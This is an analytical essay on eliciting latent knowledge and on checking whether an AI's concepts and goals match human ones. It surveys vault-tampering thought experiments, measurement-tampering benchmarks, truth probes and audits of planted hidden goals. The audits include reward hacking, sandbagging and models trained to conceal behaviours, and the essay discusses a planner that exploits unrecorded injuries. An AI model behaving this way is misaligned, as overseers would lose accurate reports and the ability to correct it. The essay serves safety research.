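People supply the training labels after watching the video, so the label for case i is H(v(zᵢ)), the same as the human simulator's answer. If the loss is the share of answers that differ from the labels, the human simulator's loss is always zero, while the direct translator's loss is zero only if the labellers are always right. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and overlook 20 well-made copies, all of which the predictor has detected. The direct translator then has a loss of 0.2%, because it gives 20 correct answers that differ from the labels, and training will favour the human simulator. Random labelling errors would not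 favour the human simulator, since neither reporter could predict them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of these claims in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If an evaluator makes mistakes during training in a way that a system can learn, any system that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

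That second theorem doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods find some functions more easily than others, and the theorem leaves open which of the two reporters they would find. It also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out a method that examines the system's internals. The result is more worrying, however, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system have the same variables and a common language. The system may therefore have exactly our concept of a diamond and still answer a question about the diamond by predicting what we would say.

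### More careful labels

One way to tell the two reporters apart is to get correct labels for cases that fool people. A trusted person could operate the vault herself, try to deceive the others, and then label the case according to what she did. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover, and she exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

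But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, also makes no mistakes in this training. It will fail when the system finds a method of tampering that relies on an undiscovered physical effect.

People could use AI assistants to learn about such effects. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always close the gap, because training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than explaining that knowledge to people. They suggest that a successor to AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far more resources to train if it also had to explain the shapes. If so, the predictor can contain knowledge that even the best-informed labellers lack. People might instead adopt the machine's model of the world, but that model may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond or a robber. Christiano and colleagues call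 this *ontology mismatch*. The labellers would then have to work out which parts of the model correspond to the diamond before they could label anything.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model on labels of varying quality and tells it how good the oversight is. In deployment, the developers ask the model to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, received similar ideas in a contest it ran in early 2022. In *ELK prize results*, the organisers objected that the simplest way to learn from such data may be to model the process that produced the labels. A model of that process need not give the truth when asked about a level of quality that the process could never reach. Experiments could help show whether real language models generalise this way, if the researchers know the answers to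 questions that the training evaluators could not work out.

### Making the human simulator costly

If the two reporters have equal loss, a training method could add a penalty that is larger for the human simulator. A penalty on complexity would do this only if the direct translator is simpler. The human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, whose size doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator only has to map the predictor's representations to human concepts, but the size of that mapping does depend on the predictor. Suppose it takes a million parameters to simulate a person. A translator for a simple predictor might need ten thousand, so the penalty would favour the translator. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, its translator might need a hundred million, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

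A penalty on computation time has the same weakness, although it seems more promising. The predictor has already computed what happens in the vault, and the direct translator can reuse that work, whereas the human simulator has to reason from the video from scratch. Christiano and colleagues think that well-chosen training questions might make human reasoning take long enough for the penalty to favor the direct translator, but they could not guarantee this.

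Another idea is to penalise a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, so this would penalise a reporter that relies on it. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and then decides to steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will steal it is still uncertain. A reporter that says what people will believe could therefore answer "safe" earlier than the direct translator could give an honest answer.

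### Rewarding answers that depend on more than the video

A vault containing the diamond and a vault containing a copy can produce the same video. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both, but the direct translator can give different answers. Several of the 197 entries to the contest therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary even when the video stays the same.

Varied answers may still be false. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state to choose at random among the stories that fit the video. We could also require the answers to be useful, for instance by rewarding the reporter when a second AI can use them to guess the predictor's internal state. But the reporter could meet this requirement by hiding a code in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

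Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly as the predictor's internal state changes. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same account of the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". A training method could therefore penalise a reporter that gives very different answers for nearby internal states. This might not work if the predictor stores its view of the vault as something like sentences, because "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" could lie close together while describing very different situations.

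These counterexamples are hypothetical, and nobody had observed them in a trained network. The Alignment Research Center rejects a method as soon as it finds one plausible case of failure, because it wants a method that will still work when systems become much more capable than people. A method that fails this standard might still work well on the networks people build, so the counterexamples are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what will happen. In 2021 Christiano gave about even odds that a solution to the strict version of the problem exists.

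### An abnormal cause behind a normal picture

The Alignment Research Center's next approach does not require finding the diamond among the predictor's variables. The owners collect cases where they know nobody tampered with anything. They then look in the predictor's workings for the reason it predicts a steady picture of a diamond in those cases. Normally, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. For a new plan, the owners ask whether the predicted picture has this normal cause or some other one.

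The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to a thief who swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames. The picture stays steady because he studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way, so the normal explanation fails, even if the copy is correct down to the last atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, but here a large disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement. The approach resembles causal theories of what a state is about, since it distinguishes the diamond from the copy by how each produces the picture.

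An abnormal cause isn't always a bad one. If the owners install a new kind of camera, the picture will have a new cause even though the diamond is safe, so somebody has to separate the false alarms from the thefts. The bigger difficulty was that nobody had satisfactorily defined what counts as an explanation of a network's behavior. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center was working on that definition, on how to decide whether an explanation covers a new case, and on how to find explanations. It thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible.

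Simpler detectors already exist. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a large variety of them on language models deliberately trained to make systematic errors when a particular cue was present. The detectors looked for internal states that differed from those in the training cases. Some separated normal from abnormal cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and Johnston and colleagues don't consider the technique ready for high-stakes use.

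### Benchmarks with faked measurements

Experiments on the vault problem need cases where a system's measurements are wrong and the researchers know it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four collections of such cases. One represents the vault in short Python programs. Each program puts a "Diamond" object in a list, then runs a robber's code and a protector's code. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one faked case, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, and other code makes the vault return the right shine and description.

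The researchers divided the cases into a trusted set, with measurements that were always correct, and an untrusted set, which included some fakes. The vault collection had 5,000 trusted cases for training and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted cases, all three measurements looked perfect although the diamond was gone. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of the real outcome without using any correct labels for the untrusted cases. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random genuine case above a random fake, so guessing gives 0.5.

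| Collection | What a fake looks like | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone but all measurements look right | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story deceives an auditor about its profits | One technique did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Unrelated edits give a text the features that the measurements look for | Two techniques beat the simple baselines |
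| Program correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | No technique made much progress beyond the simple baselines |

For the vault programs, the paper contradicts itself about how closely the four techniques matched a detector trained on correct answers. For the other collections, it reports a large gap between them.

The best technique on the stories was to train a probe on cases where the measurements disagreed, since disagreement is a sign of interference. The probe could then recognise some cases where interference had succeeded. This only helps if failed attempts leave traces like those of successful ones, which is plausible for clumsy thieves but less so for careful ones.

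The most informative failure came from a probe fitted only to the trusted cases, which is close to the owners' original plan. On the stories it scored well below 0.5, so it ranked fakes above genuine cases more often than not. Training on these easy cases did not produce a concept of the fact here, so a developer can't assume that it will. The language models were small (350 million to 7 billion parameters), and people or GPT-4 had invented all the fakes, so the scores are weak evidence of how a powerful 2026 system would do.

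### Do truth directions track truth?

If a language model had a direction in its activations for whether a statement is true, we might not need the reporter. We could give the model "The diamond is in the vault" and read the score along that direction. Researchers have found such *truth directions* by training probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". But the probe has the same problem as the reporter. That statement is true, people believe it, and it resembles many sentences in the model's training text, so the probe could have learned to detect any of these properties.

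Testing probes on negated statements separates some of these possibilities. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect on other statements of that kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, where guessing gives 0.5, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. A probe that had learned whether a city and a country belong together would behave like this. Probes in the middle layers did generalise to negated statements, so the model seems to compute something closer to truth in those layers.

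The same experiments make it seem unlikely that a single direction represents all truths. True and false sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", became separable only in later layers than true and false statements about cities. Probes also became less reliable as the number of reasoning steps grew, and explicitly instructing the model to judge correctness changed the probes' directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) similarly reports that directions for different skills are nearly at right angles to each other. A direction computed from fifty general questions with answers separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.693, which is better than using the model's own probability for an answer but too low to rely on to protect something valuable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not every language model has a consistent truth direction and that more capable models are more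 likely to have one.

According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), models encode truth as agreement with the majority of examples in their training data. If so, a common mistake could score as true, and the direction that encodes truth would be of little use where the machine is right and the people who wrote its training text were wrong.

Researchers can test whether a probe follows what a model says by having the model say things it would normally deny. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. For each figure, they collected false claims he would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements average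 0 and true ones average 1.

Fine-tuning the model to speak as a figure raised the probe's scores for his false beliefs by only 0.05, even though judges counted the model as having adopted his identity in 98% of its answers. The probe was therefore not simply tracking what the model said. A more thorough method of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and that model kept asserting the figure's false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training that made a model broadly malicious raised the scores by 0.28 for false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

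Other results make it less clear that the probe tracks truth. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figures' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average. If the rise of 0.05 is on the same scale, they scored about 0.38 before the model played anybody, well above ordinary falsehoods. So the probe may respond partly to whether many people have believed and written something. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than belief.

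A probe can also give a wrong answer because the model itself is wrong. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that researchers had given false facts, through a prompt or through fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, the truth probes largely favored the false facts. That would be a defect in a detector of truth, but the vault's owners can't expect the predictor to be right about everything. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is what the system considers most probable. The owners want a probe for the honest answer, which is the predictor's own best guess about the diamond rather than its forecast of what the owners would guess.

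*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) comes closer to this by defining a model's *default belief* as the answer it gives consistently when nothing encourages it to lie. The researchers then have the model play someone who denies the facts, and check whether eight earlier probes and a new one still recover the default belief. They drop every question that the model gets wrong by default, because they want to test knowledge the model certainly has. The default belief therefore always agrees with the truth and with what informed people think, so a probe could pass this test whether it read the model's own view or predicted an informed person's opinion.

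Most experiments of this kind share that limit, because researchers can score a probe only on statements they already know to be true or false. The impossibility theorem makes methods that look inside a system more attractive, and Friedl and colleagues call for experiments with them. But as of mid-2026 these methods offer no solution, and no one has shown that any of these probes can detect something a model knows and people don't.

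### Cases in which fact and appearance differ

Comparing verdicts can distinguish the two concepts only in cases where the fact and its appearance differ. The owners can stage some of these by swapping the diamond for a copy and labelling the case themselves, much as the hospital inspector could with an unrecorded fall. A reporter that answers "the diamond is there" has failed. One that answers "the diamond is gone" has passed, but it may still not be the direct translator, because it could be simulating a person who checks for copies.

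Questions about what follows from a deception separate the two concepts. Suppose a thief has exchanged the diamond for a perfect copy. It follows that the diamond is gone, but not that it looks gone. A machine that had only the concept of the appearance would fail to infer that the diamond is gone. The human simulator would get this right, because it models human reasoning, and anyone told about the exchange would conclude that the diamond is gone. It goes wrong only when the predictor's internal state represents the exchange but nothing the person sees reveals it. To test the inference in that case, the owners have to start from the internal state rather than from a description in words.

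An interchange intervention can tell a concept of a fact from a concept of its appearance. Suppose a researcher has found a part of the predictor that seems to carry "the diamond is there", and the reporter's answer depends on it. She starts with a base run in which the diamond is on its pedestal and the video shows it there. She then copies that part's activations from other runs into the base run and asks the reporter whether the diamond is there.

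| Source of the copied part | Answer if the part carries the fact | Answer if it carries the appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Empty pedestal, and the video shows it | no | no |
| Glass copy on the pedestal | no | yes |
| Diamond on the pedestal, but a faulty camera shows an empty one | yes | no |

If the empty pedestal were the only source, the test would give perfect interchange-intervention accuracy for either concept. Adding the glass copy and the faulty camera as sources distinguishes the two concepts, as long as the researcher restricts her alignment map enough that the map can't produce the accuracy by itself.

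She still has to know that the copy is a copy. If the part passes for every copy, screen and faulty camera she can think of, it might represent whether the diamond is there, or whether a person who had checked for all of those things would find it there. A deception that no person could detect at the time would distinguish the two. She can't stage one, but she can sometimes recognise one later. Friedl and colleagues mention the planet Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the same way, the owners could store the predictor's states and the reporter's answers, have a jeweller examine the diamond a year later, and look back at any case where his result surprised everyone. This would provide a few of the cases they need, but only deceptions that somebody eventually exposes.

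## Which kind of sameness does checking a machine's goal require?

The owners of the vault need to know whether the plan their system prefers will leave the diamond where it is, even if the system doesn't think about diamonds as a jeweller does. Similarly, the hospital inspector wants to write down the assistant's goal in words and use them to decide what the assistant may do unsupervised. That purpose sets its own standard for when two concepts are the same, and none of the six criteria matches that standard exactly.

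### Ranking outcomes alike

Let G(o) be the score that the assistant's own goal gives to an outcome o. Let T(o) be the score that the same outcome gets under the inspector's translation, "no patient is injured". The translation is adequate if, for any two outcomes a and b that the assistant could bring about,

G(a) > G(b) exactly when T(a) > T(b).

If this fails for even one pair of outcomes, then in a possible situation where those two are the only options, the assistant will go against the goal she wrote down.

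Because plans rarely have certain outcomes, the translation also has to rank gambles over outcomes correctly. Suppose one assistant scores an outcome by the number of injuries and another by the square of that number, so that each further injury adds more to the score than the last. Both prefer fewer injuries. Now suppose plan A injures exactly 5 patients, while plan B has an even chance of injuring nobody or 9. The first assistant prefers B, because its expected score is 4.5 and A's is 5. The second prefers A, because its score is 25 and B's expected score is 40.5.

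Whether a translation is adequate also depends on which outcomes the machine "could bring about". An assistant that only drafts rotas has little influence over what people write in the incident log. If the hospital lets it run the records system, it could bring about outcomes in which entries are missing, and "no patient is injured" may stop being an adequate translation even though nothing in the network has changed.

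The requirement covers how the system ranks outcomes, so its beliefs about what will happen need a separate check. The assistant that wanted to sedate everybody could rank a ward without pressure sores above a ward with them, just as a nurse would. Its plans were terrible because it didn't expect sedation to cause the sores.

| Criterion | The hospital example | As a test of the goal |
|---|---|---|
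| Same extension | INJURED and RECORDED AS INJURED agree on every note in the files, but a plan that moves the best record-keeper creates patients who are only injured | Too weak, because it covers only actual patients |
| Same intension | One possible unrecorded fall separates the two concepts. But so would a concept that differs from INJURED only for patients with wings | Stronger than necessary, because no plan gives a patient wings |
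| Same inferential role | The surgeon and the porter draw different inferences from "injured" and both prefer the ward with fewer broken hips. An assistant can answer questions with INJURED and plan with something else | Too strong if every inference counts, too weak if the test covers only its answers |
| Same place in the layout | Both concepts lie close to WOUND, PAIN and DOCTOR, but they favour different plans | Mostly beside the point |
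| Same causes and history | The assistant defers to doctors, so its word "injured" applies to injuries. It still wants to sedate everyone | Right about what the word covers, but no guide to which concept steers the plans or to what the assistant believes |
| Same causal role | Swapping the state changes which plan the assistant avoids, but swaps built from the hospital's files fit either concept | Necessary, but too weak if the swaps come only from the files |

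The inspector needs something between sameness of extension and sameness of intension. The two concepts must agree on every outcome the assistant could bring about, including those that never happen, but may differ on the rest. The agreement must hold for the state that steers the assistant's choices, so she also needs the causal test. It must also hold for the whole score. A direction that rises with injuries and slightly with likely complaints can separate injured patients from uninjured ones perfectly and still rank two wards in the wrong order.

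This assumes that the assistant can work out what its goal implies, since a limited reasoner may act differently on two equivalent goals.

### Ten plans in 10,000

Two concepts that agree on nearly every outcome may still not be close enough, because a planner doesn't come across outcomes at random. Suppose the assistant can choose among 10,000 plans for next month, and INJURED and RECORDED AS INJURED give the same verdict on 9,990 of them. Under the other ten, patients are injured in falls that nobody records. Those plans are likely to be cheap, because they save money on both preventing falls and recording them. If they are the ten cheapest, an assistant looking for the cheapest plan with no recorded injuries will choose one of them.

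Two assistants have the same concept, which agrees with the inspector's on 99.9% of plans, all but ten. An assistant that picks a plan at random will pick one of those ten once in 1,000 times on average. An assistant that picks the cheapest plan with no recorded injury will pick one of them every time, because all ten pass its test and no other plan is cheaper.

Partial search falls in between. If the assistant draws k plans at random and takes the cheapest one without a recorded injury, it goes wrong whenever the draw includes one of the ten, which happens with probability of about 1 − (1 − k/10,000)^10.

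| Plans the assistant considers | Chance that it picks a plan with unrecorded injuries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

A small mismatch therefore gets more dangerous as the planner gets better at searching. The inspector found no disagreements in 3,000 notes, but this only showed that disagreement was probably no more common than about 0.1%, which is the rate in this example.

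Where the two concepts disagree matters more than how often. If they disagreed on 1,000 plans, but all of those cost more than the cheapest plan that really injures nobody, the assistant would never choose one of them. The disagreements would then be harmless, even though the concepts would agree on only 90% of plans, compared with 99.9% in the case that ended in disaster.

The inspector can therefore test better by asking the assistant for the ten plans it rates highest and checking those. She would find all ten bad plans at once, whereas checking 300 plans at random would leave about a 74% chance of missing them all. She can't check the plans against the log, so she would have to try one on a single ward and have an extra nurse examine every patient each night. It would also help if the assistant didn't know this was a trial.

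### When one mind's concept must be computable from another's

The inspector would like some assurance, before any testing, that a capable machine has something that corresponds to her concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as the state of the gas at the two ends of a tank. Each model also contains a *latent variable* Λ, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the model uses to explain the observations. Alice might use temperature as her latent variable, while Bob might use something she has never heard of.

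The proof uses three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Temperature is one, at least approximately. You get almost the same reading at either end of the tank, and once you know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules at one end gives you no further information about the motion at the other.

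The first theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Suppose Bob's variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. If Bob's variable left open whether Alice's was high or low, then X₁ and X₂, which are independent given Bob's variable, would sometimes disagree, with X₁ indicating "high" and X₂ indicating "low". Redundancy rules this out, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's.

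The second theorem covers the case where Alice doesn't know which variable Bob uses. When the models agree on the observables and both agents' variables mediate, Alice can be sure that hers is computable from Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. One direction follows from the first theorem. For the other, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee therefore requires her variable to be computable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which makes it redundant. By this theorem, if both agents use natural latents, each can compute the other's.

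Small failures of mediation and redundancy do only limited damage. Wentworth and Lorell measure them in bits, where complete uncertainty about a fair coin toss is 1 bit. If mediation fails by ε₁ and redundancy by ε₂, knowing Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ of uncertainty about Alice's. Their example is a coin with an unknown bias. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses came up heads, and then does the same with another 1,000. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is 0. Their majorities nearly always match unless the coin is almost fair, and ε₂ is about 0.058 bits. Anyone who models the coin by its bias can therefore predict Carol's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

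In the hospital, let X₁ be a doctor's examination and X₂ an X-ray. A broken hip shows up in both, so BROKEN HIP satisfies redundancy. If the assistant makes the same predictions as the inspector about examinations and X-rays, and has a variable that explains why the two match, then that variable determines whether the hip is broken, even if the assistant's other concepts are strange. This is a better argument for shared concepts than a high similarity score.

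The theorem doesn't cover the injuries she worries about most. A fall that nobody noticed leaves no trace in the incident log or the handover notes, so INJURED isn't redundant across those two records. The same problem arises with the perfect copy of the diamond, which looks the same to the camera and weighs the same on the scales as the original. A commenter in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* makes the general point that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

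The assumption that human and machine agree on observables is another weakness. An assistant that has read every file will predict more accurately than any nurse, so their predictions won't match exactly. In the same discussion, someone who appears to be Wentworth or Lorell concedes that the theorems don't always hold when agreement is only approximate, but mentions a different version that does.

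"Computable from" is also a weak relation. Bob can satisfy the theorem by storing only X₁, as a hospital database does, and nobody would say the database has the concept BROKEN HIP. The function that recovers Alice's variable could be as complicated as the alignment maps that make any algorithm fit a network. Even if the function is simple, the theorem doesn't imply that Bob uses its output when he decides what to do.

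*Natural Latents* contains no experiments, and nobody seems to have published a test of its conditions on a trained network. In the paper's online discussion, a commenter who appears to be Wentworth or Lorell says that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably very confused. Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, among other things, as evidence that minds converge in practice. That evidence looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Gröger and colleagues have since corrected the similarity scores.

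A related theory, Sam Eisenstat's *condensation*, covers many latent variables at once. *A Summary of Condensation* explains that it compares the information in a group of observations with the total information in the variables behind them, and penalises any surplus. If two models both have no surplus for any group, each concept in one, together with the broader concepts above it, can be computed from its counterpart in the other. The worked example is a set of 36 points in four clusters. One point nearly determines the centre of its cluster, so a good model will have a variable for the centre. INJURED fits this pattern less well, because a single broken hip tells you very little about whether a faint bruise counts as an injury.

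### Does the predictor need a concept of a diamond?

Arguably, the vault problem has a solution only if the predictor also has a concept of the diamond. The problem allows the predictor's picture of the world to be as alien as you like, but it assumes that the predictor knows what happened to the diamond and that this knowledge helps it predict the video. If nothing in the predictor corresponded to the diamond, there would be no natural difference between a reporter that translates the predictor's state and one that simulates a human observer. People could then define the honest reporter only if they already knew everything the predictor knows.

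Checking a machine's goal seems to require something weaker than a shared concept. A predictor that stores the position of every atom might have no concept DIAMOND, yet its state would still determine whether there is a diamond on the pedestal. So the predictor needs information that determines the fact, and people need a translation of that information simple enough to find and check. A shared concept would provide both, which is why it would make the problem much easier.

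A stricter version of the argument requires the concept to be useful to the predictor for roughly the same reasons as it is to us. That probably demands too much. A porter can tell you where a patient is by seeing him in bed 12, and the accounts office can tell you by seeing which ward is charging for him. But the reasons still help, because they suggest where the two will disagree. If a ward goes on charging for a patient who has gone home, only the accounts office will get his location wrong.

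### Shared concepts before shared values

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems have to share concepts before anyone can try to give the systems human values. In their clearest example, a young child and an adult are sharing out juice. The child believes that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The two might agree that everyone should get the same amount and still disagree about which glasses hold the same amount.

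The ranking requirement supports part of this. "The same amount for everyone" is a poor translation of the child's goal, because the child ranks outcomes by height. Anyone who wants to check a goal by reading a sentence needs the sentence's words to mean roughly what they seem to mean.

But two agents can rank outcomes the same way without sharing concepts. If the number of patients is fixed, an agent that wants fewer injured patients will rank outcomes the same way as one that wants more uninjured ones. The order of learning is also less clear than the argument suggests. Children presumably learn what counts as cruel partly by noticing what adults condemn, so they may learn some concepts and values together.

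Rane and colleagues propose, as a target, that talking to an AI system should work as well as talking to a person. They also think the standard of proof should be higher for machines than for people, since people can assume so much about each other. The ranking requirement makes the second point more important than the first, because people communicate well despite differences in their concepts, and an assistant that would choose one of the ten bad plans could still be pleasant to talk to.

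### Similar concepts and a chance to correct them

Many people would reply that sameness is the wrong thing to look for. Rane and colleagues observe that your idea of an apple may be red and sweet while mine is green and tart, yet the two are close enough for us to talk about apples. When a difference causes trouble, we discover it in conversation and adjust. Hu similarly observes that you can teach somebody what an avocado is with a few examples, and the boundary they draw around the concept will usually be close enough to yours for practical purposes.

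A lot of everyday experience supports the reply, and it may describe how hospitals manage with nurses. But it depends on someone noticing the mistakes. Suppose the hospital bans each of the ten cheap plans as soon as somebody discovers that it caused unrecorded injuries. If staff always discover this after one month's use, the problem ends after ten bad months. If they have a one-in-five chance of discovering it each month, each plan lasts five months on average, and the ten together last about fifty. An assistant that also assigns staff could lower that chance further just by following its goal, since fewer injuries are recorded when nobody notices falls.

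A planner buying avocados searches for the cheapest object that barely counts as one, which a human shopper doesn't do. This makes it much harder for the planner's concept to be "close enough for practical purposes." Relying on similar concepts and correcting mistakes is reasonable when people can see and reverse the mistakes, and when the system has no influence over whether people see them. An inspector could try to establish that these conditions hold instead of establishing that the concepts are the same, and sometimes that may be easier.

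### If there is no fact about the goal

So far we have assumed that the assistant has a goal and asked how to put it into words. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a doubt about that assumption in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They wanted labelled examples of AI systems that deceive strategically, to test detectors on. To label an example, you have to say what the model believes and is trying to achieve. They think this is difficult at best, and that for current language models there may be no fact that settles the answer.

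One of their illustrations is a dog that whines at the door and, when its owner opens it, runs out to play. The dog might be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it might have learned only that whining opens doors. To tell the difference, they suggest seeing what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical, because a dog that models its owner's beliefs should change its approach. A similar doubt applies to a model that researchers trained to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to summarise applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which could be a plan to conceal its reasons or a habit of phrasing.

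The hospital assistant might likewise have a habit of rejecting plans whose descriptions resemble ones that training penalised. To test for this, the inspector could tell it that the patients on one ward are mannequins for a fire drill. A system that aims to prevent injuries should then accept a plan that drops a few of the mannequins. If it still refuses, and nothing suggests it disbelieved her, habit is the better explanation.

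She can also look for choices that no goal would produce. If the assistant prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, whatever she tells it about their consequences, then no ranking of outcomes fits its behaviour and she has no goal to translate. Smith and colleagues add that models readily play roles, and that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes. The assistant may therefore rank outcomes differently from one conversation to the next.

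The ranking requirement makes some of this indeterminacy harmless. The inspector needn't care whether the goal is about injured patients or unhurt ones if both interpretations rank every reachable outcome alike. But if nothing settles whether the goal is about injuries or records of injuries, the assistant's behaviour after an unrecorded fall is also undetermined, and she shouldn't approve the assistant for a job where unrecorded falls can happen.

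### Whole thoughts as the unit

A goal involves more than a concept. The assistant might want no patient to be injured, expect no patient to be injured, or believe that no patient is injured, and the concept INJURED occurs in all three states. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that interpretability should therefore aim at whole *propositional attitudes*, meaning beliefs, desires and similar states together with the propositions they are about. He calls this propositional interpretability.

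The order in which concepts combine also matters. "No doctor blames a nurse" and "no nurse blames a doctor" contain the same concepts but rank outcomes differently. A list of a network's active features wouldn't distinguish the two. Since the ranking requirement applies to complete goals, it fits Chalmers's proposal better than it fits a search for single concepts.

An inspector who checks whole attitudes still has to consider concepts. She would write down the attitude as a sentence, "the assistant wants no patient to be injured", and that sentence is adequate only if "injured" covers the right outcomes. But whole attitudes give her more to test, because a desire affects choices in ways that a concept alone does not.

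### What audits of planted goals have found

Researchers have tried goal reading on models whose goals they planted themselves. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a language model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the process that scored it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 test, teams couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming when they had only ordinary access to them.

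Games with human auditors are slow, and players can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated the process. They built 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of deferring to users who are wrong, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The investigator succeeded if another language model judged that one of the guesses matched the known description.

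| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes varied openings of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that helps to make the target write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Summaries of conversations from an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| A version of the target that they pushed along an "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

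The honesty direction made results worse because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Tools that read a model's internals helped on some models, but never as much as the best prompting tools. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the models to hide it. Averaged over tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to 22.2% for the hardest.

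Some failures happened because the investigator did not find the right description of the model's behavior. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model grew more excited as a conversation went on. Summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. The two descriptions predict the same behavior in many conversations, but they differ when, for example, a user asks for harsh criticism in the twentieth message.

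These audits succeeded if a third party judged that two English descriptions matched. Some guesses failed this test, as "flattery" did in that case, but the test doesn't show whether the winning guess ranks outcomes as the model does. The investigator also got credit for one right guess among ten, whereas the hospital inspector has to act on a single guess. The planted behaviours began as English descriptions, so these models were unlikely to have a goal that English has no words for. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that models with narrowly planted behaviours may be easier to audit than models that develop a fault by themselves.

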